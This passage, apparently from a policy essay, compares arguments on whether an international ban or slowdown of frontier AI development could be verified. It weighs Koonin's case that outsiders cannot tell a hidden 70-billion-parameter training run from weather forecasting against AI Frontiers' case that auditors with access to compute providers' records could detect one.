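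*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and relies instead on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Katzke and Futerman also expect little need for force, because the prospect of a great-power conflict may be enough of a deterrent. Both positions are easier to accept if a violator would gain little. If it would gain more, the first table shows that no realistic level of detection is high enough without some way to impose a loss, because L would be close to zero.

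### Whether present methods are enough

The sharpest disagreement is between people who think a ban on AI development can't be verified and people who think a slowdown could begin with existing methods. Koonin (2026) argues in *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, that a ban can't be verified. Nuclear inspectors can visit enrichment plants and weigh uranium, whereas AI development involves chips that are on general sale, published research, and models that anyone can copy in seconds. He writes that training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks the same from the outside as forecasting the weather.

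He adds that countries keep agreements while compliance demands little of them. Climate treaties have repeatedly fallen short of their aims, and limits on nuclear weapons worked only where the United States and its allies kept up pressure on particular states. The temptation to cheat on an AI ban would grow with AI's military value. Like Dodge and Hochberg, he thinks a ban would mainly hold back open societies. Voters there would also give up better medicine and higher productivity, which would make it hard for their governments to maintain a ban for long.

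AI Frontiers would rely on foreign auditors inside the companies, and these auditors could start without any new technology. Scher and Thiergart, however, want substantial time to prepare first.

Much of this disagreement is about access, as Koonin's own example shows. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP for each parameter and each token of text. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or six months on 1,000 H100s. Satellite images couldn't distinguish that from weather forecasting, so Koonin is right about what outsiders can see. But AI Frontiers is also right about what an auditor could find in a company's ordinary systems. The company renting out the computers would know that one customer had used 1,000 chips for half a year, and an auditor with its records could ask to see the forecasts.

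Sources still disagree about whether governments would let the auditors in, and whether projects that the auditors never see would matter. On the first point, Koonin cites states that signed agreements and then broke them, whereas AI Frontiers argues that auditors would reveal little that rivals can't already steal.

How reliable detection must be depends on how long the restraint has to last. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s couldn't train a model near the frontier during a slowdown of a year or two, but better training methods could make such a site a serious threat later. Present detection methods might therefore be good enough for a short slowdown that two governments both wanted, but too weak for the decades-long ban in the MIRI draft.
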